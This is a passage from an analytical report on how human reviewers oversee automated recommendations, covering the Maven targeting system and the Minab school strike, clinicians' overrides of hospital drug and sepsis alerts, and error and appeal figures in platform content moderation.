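Maven's part in the strike is disputed. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. It puts a yellow box around possible targets on a user's screen and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the headquarters for the war, has said that humans make the final decisions to strike. His statement does not establish how long they have to decide or what they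 can see.

The unnamed sources in Albergotti blame people rather than AI. They think the base was probably on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) calls AI's role unclear, but also reports a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

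These accounts may be compatible, since Maven could have selected or ranked a site that people had recorded wrongly years before. If it did, the reviewers did not correct Maven's output, and Minab was a failure of AI oversight. If Maven had no part in choosing the site, Minab was a failure to check a human-made record and is weaker evidence about how people oversee AI. It would still be relevant, because a reviewer who checks an AI recommendation against a stale database will find that the two agree.

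### Pace, staff and what reviewers had learned

According to White House figures that Klare reports, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 38 days to 8 April, or about 340 a day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said that the software had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind it may be unable to keep up. The load was already growing before the first strike. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on The Washington Post, describes reams of intelligence for each target and hundreds of new locations added in the preceding weeks.

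Pace is a less convincing explanation for the first day, when many of the targets had been on file for years. Albergotti thinks an internet search or a closer look at the satellite images could have prevented the disaster. If such a check takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 people. A military headquarters is large enough to have spared them. Finding the time would have been harder later in the war, with hundreds of new strikes every day and damage reports to assess.

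The Pentagon had also cut some of the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. In 2022, Congress directed it to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later sharply reduced in size. Wes Bryant, who worked at the center, told the AP that the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He also said the lists were already known to be out of date during his time at the Pentagon. The cuts therefore ended an attempt to fix the lists rather than causing their original inaccuracy.

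In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials say the abandoned programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. It called for mapping where civilians were in real time, which could have revealed a school in session. Some of these officials may be defending their own work, but their argument is plausible for Minab, because a civilian-harm team would have looked for the missing fact.

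There is also evidence of a skill shortage. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, described targeting to the Los Angeles Times as a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. This is a shortage of professional skill, which is different from not knowing how Maven fails. Shanahan also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, which places responsibility above the individual reviewer.

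Established reporting doesn't cover what errors Maven's users were trained to expect. The question matters because Maven has so many users. It had more than 20,000 in May 2025, and CSIS infers that it had about 80,000 a year later, based on the growth rate that Palantir, which builds the software, claims. If that is right, at least about three-quarters of them had used it for a year or so at most. They may have had excellent instruction, but few can have had long experience with its mistakes.

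Training alone might have prevented the strike on the school, if it had taught the final reviewers to compare every old target with recent images and public records. But making that check compulsory would have avoided relying on each reviewer to remember it under pressure. Linking the analyst's tool to the target database would probably have been more reliable still, because the correct information already existed.

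### Findings and leaks

Much of this account of Minab, including the analyst's note, the unconnected database and the role of Maven, comes from unnamed officials or from reports that quote them. Another unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Formal investigators were to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike, so their findings should show what the reviewers knew and what training they had.

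The Pentagon has said little in public. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Cooper acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was responsible. The military also delayed an intelligence review related to the strike, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By mid-September the administration had still not released the investigation's findings. After a missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Defense Department took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details.

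A fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council reported in September 2026 that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The mission described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It concluded that the United States had acted recklessly and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the country had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

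The mission had no access to American targeting records that would show who reviewed the building or how, and it wrote to Washington three times without a reply. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. Even a convincing finding of recklessness would not show whether poor training was to blame, because people can take an unjustified risk out of ignorance, haste or indifference, and only ignorance is clearly a training problem.

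### Maven in Syria and Somalia

A single strike cannot show whether Maven makes errors more or less common. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation by Shabibi (2026), examines the system's earlier use. The US military introduced Maven in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, and trained its models for Somalia on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after the system was introduced, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm.

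This is a before-and-after comparison, so the increase could have other causes, such as more strikes or looser rules for approving them. Maven's integration lead described Somalia at the time as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, which suggests that restraint was weak for reasons unrelated to software. The comparison still counts against the claim that AI made these strikes safer. It is weaker evidence about reviewers, because it doesn't separate trained people from untrained ones, or errors in Maven's output from errors in how people used it.

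A strike in the Syrian village of Barisha shows how hard it can be to separate the last two. In October 2019 American forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home, and that the attack killed his two friends and tore off his arm. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

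If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and a person mistakenly treated it as a threat. Training could have addressed that mistake by teaching commanders that detecting an object is not the same as identifying it. But Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. For seven years, anyone who studied the strike from public sources would have missed Maven's role, and public accounts of other old cases may have the same gap.

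### Hindsight and the missing successes

Hindsight makes an error look easy to catch, and so makes the reviewer who missed it look badly trained. The wall, the entrances and the play area look like obvious clues now that people know the building in Minab was a school, but before the strike they were a few details about one of more than a thousand targets. Similarly, the crew of the *Vincennes* had to interpret the track of a climbing aircraft during a sea battle, whereas investigators could replay the data at leisure.

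Investigators could partly correct for this by disguising the original file, mixing it with files on genuine targets, and giving the set to reviewers who do not know which one led to a disaster. If well-trained reviewers usually flagged the school and ordinary ones usually didn't, it would be reasonable to blame training. If both groups missed it, the problem would be in the file. No published account of the Minab strike describes such a test.

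Poor training is also an easy cause to find, because no crew has practised for everything and an investigator can nearly always name something it wasn't taught. More training is easy to recommend because it disrupts a command less than a new doctrine, a slower campaign or a replacement database would. Central Command commissioned the Minab investigation and was itself reviewing the findings in July, so it has a reason to prefer causes other than its own decisions. Other remedies are easy to recommend too, however. After Minab, some targeting experts proposed more automation, such as a check of target lists against Google Maps that would flag anomalies for people to review.

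The largest gap in accident investigations is that they leave out the cases that went well. Suppose that reviewers let ten wrong targets through in a campaign. If they rejected 200 other wrong targets, they missed 10 of 210, or about 5%. If they rejected only five others, they missed 10 of 15, or about 67%. Investigators who looked only at the ten accidents could not tell these two campaigns apart. To do so, and to judge what training contributed, they would need records of the wrong targets that reviewers rejected, along with the training of everyone who reviewed them.

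## Hospital records of how clinicians respond to computer alerts

Accident inquiries leave out the errors that reviewers caught, whereas hospital software logs every alert it displays and what the clinician does next. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than machine learning, but clinicians still act as reviewers when they respond to them.

*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes the medication alerts at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. When a doctor signed a set of orders, the software compared each drug with the patient's allergies and other medicines, using a commercial database that grades drug interactions by severity. If it found a conflict, a window opened and blocked further work until the doctor clicked "Override", which placed the order, or "Erase Order", which cancelled it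 and counted as accepting the alert. One order could trigger up to 18 alerts, and those in the same window had the same font and colour. An interaction alert showed only the two categories of drug, so doctors had to click again to see which medicines were involved or how dangerous the combination was.

### Why an override may be correct

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies, found that some clinicians overrode alerts because the patient had taken the same drug combination safely for years, or because the allergy in the record was a mistake. Others thought the benefit outweighed the risk.

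Some alerts are faulty or come at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one that asked doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines and fired if they began before the pharmacist had finished. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing an alert about resuscitation status because it appeared when they opened the chart for another reason.

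Clinicians may also know something relevant that the alert does not use. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had used such a painkiller before, and the figures imply that they overrode only 4% when the patient had not. This difference shows that the clinicians were not dismissing warnings at random, although a drug that a patient has tolerated so far may still be unsafe.

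### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

Clinicians override about four in five warnings about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and calculated a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. For drug alerts of all kinds, Poly and colleagues found rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) reported that prescribers observed on three cardiology wards in England overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

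To find out which overrides were justified, researchers ask pharmacists or physicians to review patients' charts against criteria drawn from guidelines. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that between 3.2% and more than 90% of overrides of interaction alerts were inappropriate. This range makes the override rate nearly useless as a measure of failure. If clinicians override 80 of 100 alerts, anywhere from about three to more than 72 of those overrides could be wrong.

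The studies differed in their criteria and in the alerts they covered. Chart reviewers within each study usually agreed closely, so disagreement between them is not the main reason for the spread. Two of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed took place in intensive care units in 2016 and 2017, and clinicians there overrode about 87% and 92% of interaction alerts. Chart reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate in the first study and 82% in the second. Doctors' training is unlikely to have differed that much. Inappropriate overrides do cause harm, however. Five of the 23 studies looked for adverse drug effects after such overrides, and all five found an increase.

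Alert logs also miss some failures. A clinician who accepts a mistaken alert makes a commission error, but the log records a success. If the software fails to warn about a dangerous prescription, there is no alert to log, so an omission error goes unrecorded. The logs are therefore mainly evidence about alerts that clinicians were wrong to override.

Researchers often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue without measuring it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Ray and colleagues would instead look for a large and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, which requires someone to judge the responses, not just count clicks.

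### Volume and repetition

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations of alert fatigue. Clinicians might have too much to sort through, or they might gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. The study used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City, who received about 1.27 million reminders for recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

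The results support overload more than habituation. Clinicians who received more than about three reminders per visit accepted 16% of them, while the others accepted 27%. After adjustment for other differences, each extra reminder per visit was associated with a 30% fall in the likelihood of acceptance. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year was associated with a further 10% fall. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not generally decline over time. The only clear drop was for a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

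Clinicians may still respond to alerts less over time in other settings. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But clinicians overrode 34% to 40% of the painkiller warnings each year from 2020 to 2024, with no upward trend.

The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference in New York. This is weak evidence that haste doesn't matter, because a clinician with few patients may still be rushed, and the records didn't measure time pressure. Fatigue may also not explain the effect of repetition. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, but many had presumably made up their minds the first time and had no new reason to change them.

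The New York study mostly compares clinicians with one another, so it cannot show that the same person would respond better to fewer alerts. Bayview provides a more direct test because it stopped displaying interaction alerts of intermediate severity in January 2014, and told staff by email. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the acceptance rate rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

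Even this small gain may not mean that clinicians behaved differently. Among orders that triggered a single alert, clinicians accepted 2.1% of interaction alerts before the change and 3.9% afterwards. But the first figure includes both intermediate and severe alerts, while the second includes only severe ones. If clinicians had always accepted about 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would explain the whole rise.

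Clinicians' response to the alerts that stayed the same is a better test, because fewer interruptions should have left them more attention for these. But they accepted 7.7% of duplicate-drug alerts both before and after the change, and their acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. Ancker and colleagues cite a slightly better result at another hospital, where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Cutting the number of alerts probably helps, but less than the New York figures suggest.

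Ordinary alerts remain common and mostly ineffective. In *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, which includes data from after the acute phase of the COVID-19 pandemic, clinicians saw an average of 6.5 alerts per visit and acted on 14.65%. Hospitals may keep such alerts partly because administrators and clinicians want different things from them. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found that administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or react to safety events, while clinicians wanted it to change treatment and improve outcomes.

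### Severity levels and hard stops

Some hospitals divide alerts into tiers, so that alerts for the most dangerous drug combinations look different or are harder to override. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for interactions. Only one displayed its alerts in tiers. The two centres generated 71,350 alerts over a year.

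| | Tiered alerts | Untiered alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All interaction alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |

The tiered hospital used hard stops for the most severe alerts, which prevent a clinician from going ahead, so the 100% acceptance rate is not evidence of better judgement. The moderate alerts are more informative, since clinicians accepted them nearly three times as often at the tiered hospital. But this compares only two hospitals, which may have differed in their staff, patients and prescribing training.

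Comparing alerts within a single hospital removes most of those differences. At the hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, the system intercepted 96.91% of prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those with a warning and 0.99% of those with only a reminder. The hospital used reminders mainly for lower-risk problems, so some of the gap reflects sensible priorities. The way the alerts were displayed and enforced probably accounts for much of the rest.

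An alert can also work quickly when it recommends something specific. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes a pop-up for clinicians treating outpatients with bacterial sinusitis. Researchers first ran the alert silently in the background and then displayed it. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, while supportive care changed little, so a general improvement in treatment is an unlikely explanation. Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the alert, which was long enough to follow a good recommendation but would rarely be long enough to find an error in a bad one. The alert fired less often over time, perhaps because prescribers had learned from it.

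### Warnings from machine-learning models

Machine-learning warnings can be much rarer than drug alerts, and in some hospitals clinicians respond to them more often. Recent figures come from *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients* (Jang, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), and *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap*, in which the software vendor AgileMD summarizes Yale's experience with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

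| Warning | What counted as a response | Response |
|---|---|---|
| MedGuard, which flags prescriptions with no matching diagnosis (Taiwan, 2023) | Accepting a suggested diagnosis or making another correction | 57% of flagged prescriptions |
| DeepCARS, which predicts cardiac arrest (South Korea, 2024–25) | Specialist consultation, transfer to intensive care, or a decision to forgo life support | 59% of flagged patients |
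| Epic Sepsis Model (Yale, 2023) | Acknowledging the alert | 13% of alerts |
| eCART, AgileMD's tool for spotting deterioration (Yale) | A nurse completing a sepsis screen or an assessment of concern | Over 90% of flagged patients |

These rates measure different things. Accepting a MedGuard suggestion usually meant adding a diagnosis to the chart, which is easier than giving up a prescription. A doctor could add one just to clear the alert, and Liu and colleagues did not check whether the added diagnoses were right. Some of the researchers have ties to the company that makes MedGuard. MedGuard's high acceptance rate is still consistent with the older finding about alert volume, because the software flagged only 2.28% of prescriptions.

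MedGuard's acceptance rate fell from 72% to 51% over the year and then levelled off. The fall could reflect alert fatigue or a change in who was using the system. The number of doctors using it grew from 17 to 44 as new departments joined, and acceptance ranged from 97% in ophthalmology to zero in rheumatology, so the average could have fallen even if no individual doctor's acceptance rate did.

During a severe staff shortage at a South Korean hospital, doctors actively responded to most DeepCARS warnings and only observed the other 41% of flagged patients. The mass resignation of trainee doctors had forced the hospital to cut its working beds from 1,178 to 880. The patients who were only observed died much less often than those who received an active response (9.7% against 34.8% in the paper's abstract, and 1.8% against 38.2% in its results). Jang and colleagues take this as a sign that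 the doctors recognised which warnings mattered. They may be right, but the comparison overstates how well the doctors did this, because decisions to forgo life support counted as active responses and many of the patients in those cases were already expected to die.

The Epic Sepsis Model fits the older pattern of many alerts and little response. It fired more than 140,000 times at Yale in ten months. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an evaluation in which only 12% of flagged patients developed sepsis during the rest of their stay, so clinicians would have to assess eight patients to find one case. Ancker and colleagues describe probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as it proves right. Yale's 13% acknowledgment rate looks like an example, though the 12% figure comes from a different evaluation and the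 match may be a coincidence. Probability matching would be unsafe here, because staff who acknowledged a random 13% of alerts would miss 87% of the true ones.

Yale's success with eCART shows that staff in the same health system can respond far more often. But Yale also tracked whether staff completed each step and gave rapid response nurses a separate procedure. The new model, the procedures, the monitoring and any instruction were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The same is true of TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins that was associated with lower mortality in a study across several hospitals. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, credits much of TREWS's success to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it, but notes that TREWS also differed from Epic's model in its data, prediction target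 and institutional support.

One health system made a newer Epic sepsis model visible to clinicians in August 2024. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports that 1.21% of hospital stays over the next four months ended in death, compared with an estimated 1.82% without the model. This result is encouraging, but without response rates it doesn't show whether clinicians caught the model's errors or just followed a model that was usually helpful.

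### What training might add

Hospitals have mostly tried to improve the alerts rather than train the people who receive them. The common remedies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review are filtering alerts by severity or relevance and tailoring them to the patient's condition and test results. Studies of staff training without changes to the alerts are rare, and there is little evidence of how long any benefit lasts.

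The closest example concerns bedside monitor alarms. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* compares nurses who received a reminder of good practice with a control group. Of the nurses who received the reminder, 85.2% reported alarms to the patient's primary nurse, compared with 63.5% of the controls, and 85.2% adjusted the alarm limits, compared with 78.8%. The reminder also covered electrode care and cancelling unnecessary measurements. These habits prevent false alarms, so some of the benefit of training may come from fewer false alarms rather than better judgment.

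More professional training does not necessarily make clinicians accept more alerts. In the New York study, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians accepted 0.2%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may defer to the software because they have studied less pharmacology, or because they follow guidelines more closely. Nobody checked which group's decisions were right more often.

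Clinicians overrode 4% of painkiller warnings for one group of patients and 60% for another, and prescribers in a single hospital heeded nearly all mandatory alerts and almost no reminders. A lack of training cannot by itself explain such differences, because a doctor's training does not change between one alert and the next. Poor training could still make every response somewhat worse, and better alerts might make training more effective, as extra time did in the invented example of hurried reviewers. A course on sepsis warnings will probably achieve little while seven out of eight are false. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports that many of the trainees surveyed found sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful, and it recommends redesigning them.

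Training looks most promising where clinicians handle one kind of alert well and another badly. In one outpatient study that Poly and colleagues include, chart reviewers judged 92% of allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of overrides for drug interactions and 12% for doses in patients with poor kidney function. Clinicians may have known too little about interactions and kidney dosing, which a course could teach. General carelessness would not produce such a gap between alert types. Ray and colleagues, discussing a similar pattern, think clinicians may have underestimated interaction alerts because of misjudgement or poor design. Pharmacology lessons would do less about design problems such as the one at Bayview, where a doctor had to click again to learn which drugs an alert was about.

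## Human reviewers in content moderation

Social media companies have somewhat better evidence of reviewer error than hospitals do, because they re-check samples of their moderators' decisions and let users appeal. Hospital logs record what clinicians did with an alert, but not whether they were right. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, also requires large platforms to publish figures on errors and appeals. Many of these figures combine decisions made by software with decisions made by people, which limits their use as evidence about training.

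### From flag to audit

According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), software checks a post first. It may match the post to a known violation, or use AI to estimate how likely the post is to break a rule. It can then remove the post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or send it to a human reviewer. In the first half of 2025, software made 81% of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary content in the EU. Reviewers handle the posts the software sends them and reports from users.

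The queue ranks posts by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. The reviewer, who often specialises in one policy area or region, compares the post with Facebook's written rules. A tool may highlight slurs, and pop-up notes explain what certain words mean. The reviewer then decides whether the post breaks a rule and, if so, marks which one. Meta trains its software on these labels, so the software can learn mistakes that many reviewers share.

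The report gives a median of 9.2 hours between a user's notice of illegal content and Meta's first action, but no time target for reviewers. A notice could spend most of that time in the queue, so we can infer little from the median about how long anyone looked at the post.

Finally, auditors re-check random samples of decisions by both software and reviewers. Meta measures these decisions against its "expectations for policy enforcement", a narrower standard than whether they were right.

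### Agreement with an auditor

Meta does not publish a formula for reviewers' accuracy. The simplest one would be:

accuracy score = audited decisions that match the auditor's / all audited decisions

If an auditor re-checks 100 of a moderator's decisions and agrees with 95, the moderator's score is 95%. But both may be wrong about six of those 95 posts, perhaps because neither could see the context. If so, and the moderator was right in two of the five disagreements, the moderator's true accuracy is 91%. The score mainly measures consistency, so a team that consistently applies a bad rule can score 100%. Consistency is still worth having because users should get the same decision whoever reviews their post.

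A moderator can also score high while failing completely at oversight. If the software is right about 95 of 100 flagged posts, a moderator who accepts every flag scores 95% but misses all five errors, a miss rate of 100%. A second moderator who catches four of the five errors but wrongly overrides four correct flags also scores 95%, with a miss rate of 20%.

The same problem appears in the figures platforms publish about their software. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects these figures from the first DSA reports to follow a common template, which cover the second half of 2025. Precision is the share of flagged items that broke a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software flagged.

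| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

By YouTube's own figures, its software was 98.9% accurate on users' content but flagged fewer than two in every 1,000 items that broke the rules. Both figures can presumably be true because nearly all videos and comments are harmless, so software that flags almost nothing is almost always right. Platforms may also have defined the measures differently, so ranking them by this table is risky.

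At Meta, human reviewers often decide which items broke a rule, so their training can affect the measurements as well as the moderation. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise in late 2025 from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this to better reviewer training and improved workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) had given the same explanation for several increases on Facebook and Instagram.

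If the true amount of nudity stayed the same and the new labels are right, the reviewers had missed between about a fifth and almost half of it. That would be a large effect, but Meta changed the workflows at the same time, and the reviewers may have become stricter.

### Weeks of training and speakers of Maltese

Meta discloses little about how it trains moderators. Its Facebook report describes "extensive training" for new reviewers, followed by regular further training and tests with specific examples. The only duration it gives is "several weeks" for people who review allegedly illegal content, some of whom learn a speciality such as defamation. The report does not give pass marks, the frequency of refreshers or whether reviewers practise on the software's known mistakes.

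The report lists 3,045 reviewers for Spanish across Facebook and Instagram, 635 for German, three each for Estonian and Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. About 4,600 more worldwide handled material, such as nudity, that Meta thinks requires no language skills. Euronews (2024) found similar gaps at TikTok, which had six moderators for Estonian and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish in the first half of 2024. These gaps are failures of hiring rather than training, because training in a platform's rules does not teach reviewers a language.

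Meta's figures don't show more errors in languages with few reviewers. The company reports how often it restores posts that its software removed, and the rate for Facebook was 24.7% in Maltese, 6.4% in Estonian and 20.6% in Spanish, which has thousands of reviewers. The software may be more accurate in Estonian. But Estonian speakers may also appeal less, or no reviewer may be able to recognize that their appeals are right, so a low restoration rate is evidence of accuracy only if competent reviewers are checking for mistakes.

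Platforms are also employing fewer moderators. TikTok's EU total fell from 6,354 in 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to the trade newsletter Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). The same newsletter (2026) put Meta's at about 5,900, down from about 7,700 in March, as Meta moved work to AI. If software handles the easy posts, the remaining moderators may not have less time for each post, but they will see a harder mix, so their error rate could rise even if their training improves.

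### Errors and successful appeals

In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that its review teams made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases, a figure that still circulates. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta estimated that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. That implies a similar error rate of about one in ten, but it covers only removals and includes those made by software. Meta reported a similar rate for the following quarter, apart from a brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals. Better training for moderators would not have prevented the bug, though alert reviewers might have noticed its effects sooner.

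Users have contested 165 million decisions across all platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act and won 30% of the time, according to the European Commission. On Facebook in the first half of 2025, people appealed against 2.25 million removals of ordinary content, and Meta restored 786,000 items, or 35 for every 100 appeals. When users complained that Facebook had left up a post they had reported, Meta removed it about 10% of the time.

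These percentages are not error rates, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have been wronged. Meta also warns that some restored posts had broken the rules and some wrong removals are never reversed. The 786,000 restored items were 3.3% of everything Facebook removed. If about a tenth of those removals were wrong, as Meta's later worldwide estimate suggests, appeals corrected only about a third of the mistakes.

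In these figures, calculated from Meta's report, success varied greatly with the reason for removal. The last column is approximate because some restorations relate to appeals from an earlier period.

| Reason for removal | Removals made by software | Items restored per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55 |
| Spam | 99% | 27 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17 |
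| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12 |

Meta restored less content where people had made most of the removals. This may be because moderators are more accurate than the software, even on subjects as difficult as bullying. It may also be because whoever decides the appeal uses the same rules, sees the same fragment of a conversation and so repeats the mistake. Moderators would then look well trained because nobody with better information had checked their decisions.

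Reviewers from outside the company provide a partial test of its moderation decisions. Under the DSA, users can take a dispute to an independent settlement body. According to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, in more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms, these bodies overturned 52% of the decisions they resolved. They overturned 295 of 491 Facebook decisions (60%), and Meta implemented only 32% of the bodies' decisions. Users probably bring their strongest cases, so the 60% doesn't mean that most of Facebook's decisions are wrong. The bodies also often lack information. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest by number of disputes received, reports that in most cases about suspended accounts, platforms do not supply the content it needs to review the decision.

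Reversal figures will also be hard to compare over time. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made binding Meta's commitments to simplify reporting and appeals within four months. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), users will reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Simpler procedures should bring in more complaints from people with weaker cases and from people who had previously given up, so the success rate could rise or fall even if moderators perform exactly as before.

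The data often don't show whether a person was involved in a moderation decision, and this is the largest gap for judging oversight. The DSA requires platforms to send a record of each decision to a public database, including whether they used automation. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram labelled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated, although their own reports describe extensive automation. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as manual, even though it supposedly made them on the day the content appeared. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its terms, but the database holds only about 170,000 such actions. Unless researchers know which decisions reviewers saw, they cannot work out how often reviewers let the software's errors stand.

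### A father's photograph

In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on a case in which a human reviewer upheld a mistaken flag. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom Hill calls Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had copied the pictures to his Google account, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. A human reviewer agreed, and Google disabled the account and reported him.

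Mark appealed and explained the infection, but Google refused to restore the account. The San Francisco police obtained the account's contents, investigated and concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused. It told Hill that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the picture, and that a later check of the account had found another troubling item, a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman.

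Google's answer suggests that its reviewers knew medical photographs could cause false alarms and looked for signs of illness. More medical knowledge might have helped them recognise swelling without redness. But it might have made no difference, because a picture a parent takes for a doctor can look the same as one taken for abuse. The two differ in purpose, and the evidence of purpose was in the nurse's request, which the reviewer presumably could not see. The reviewer lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and training could have supplied only part of it.

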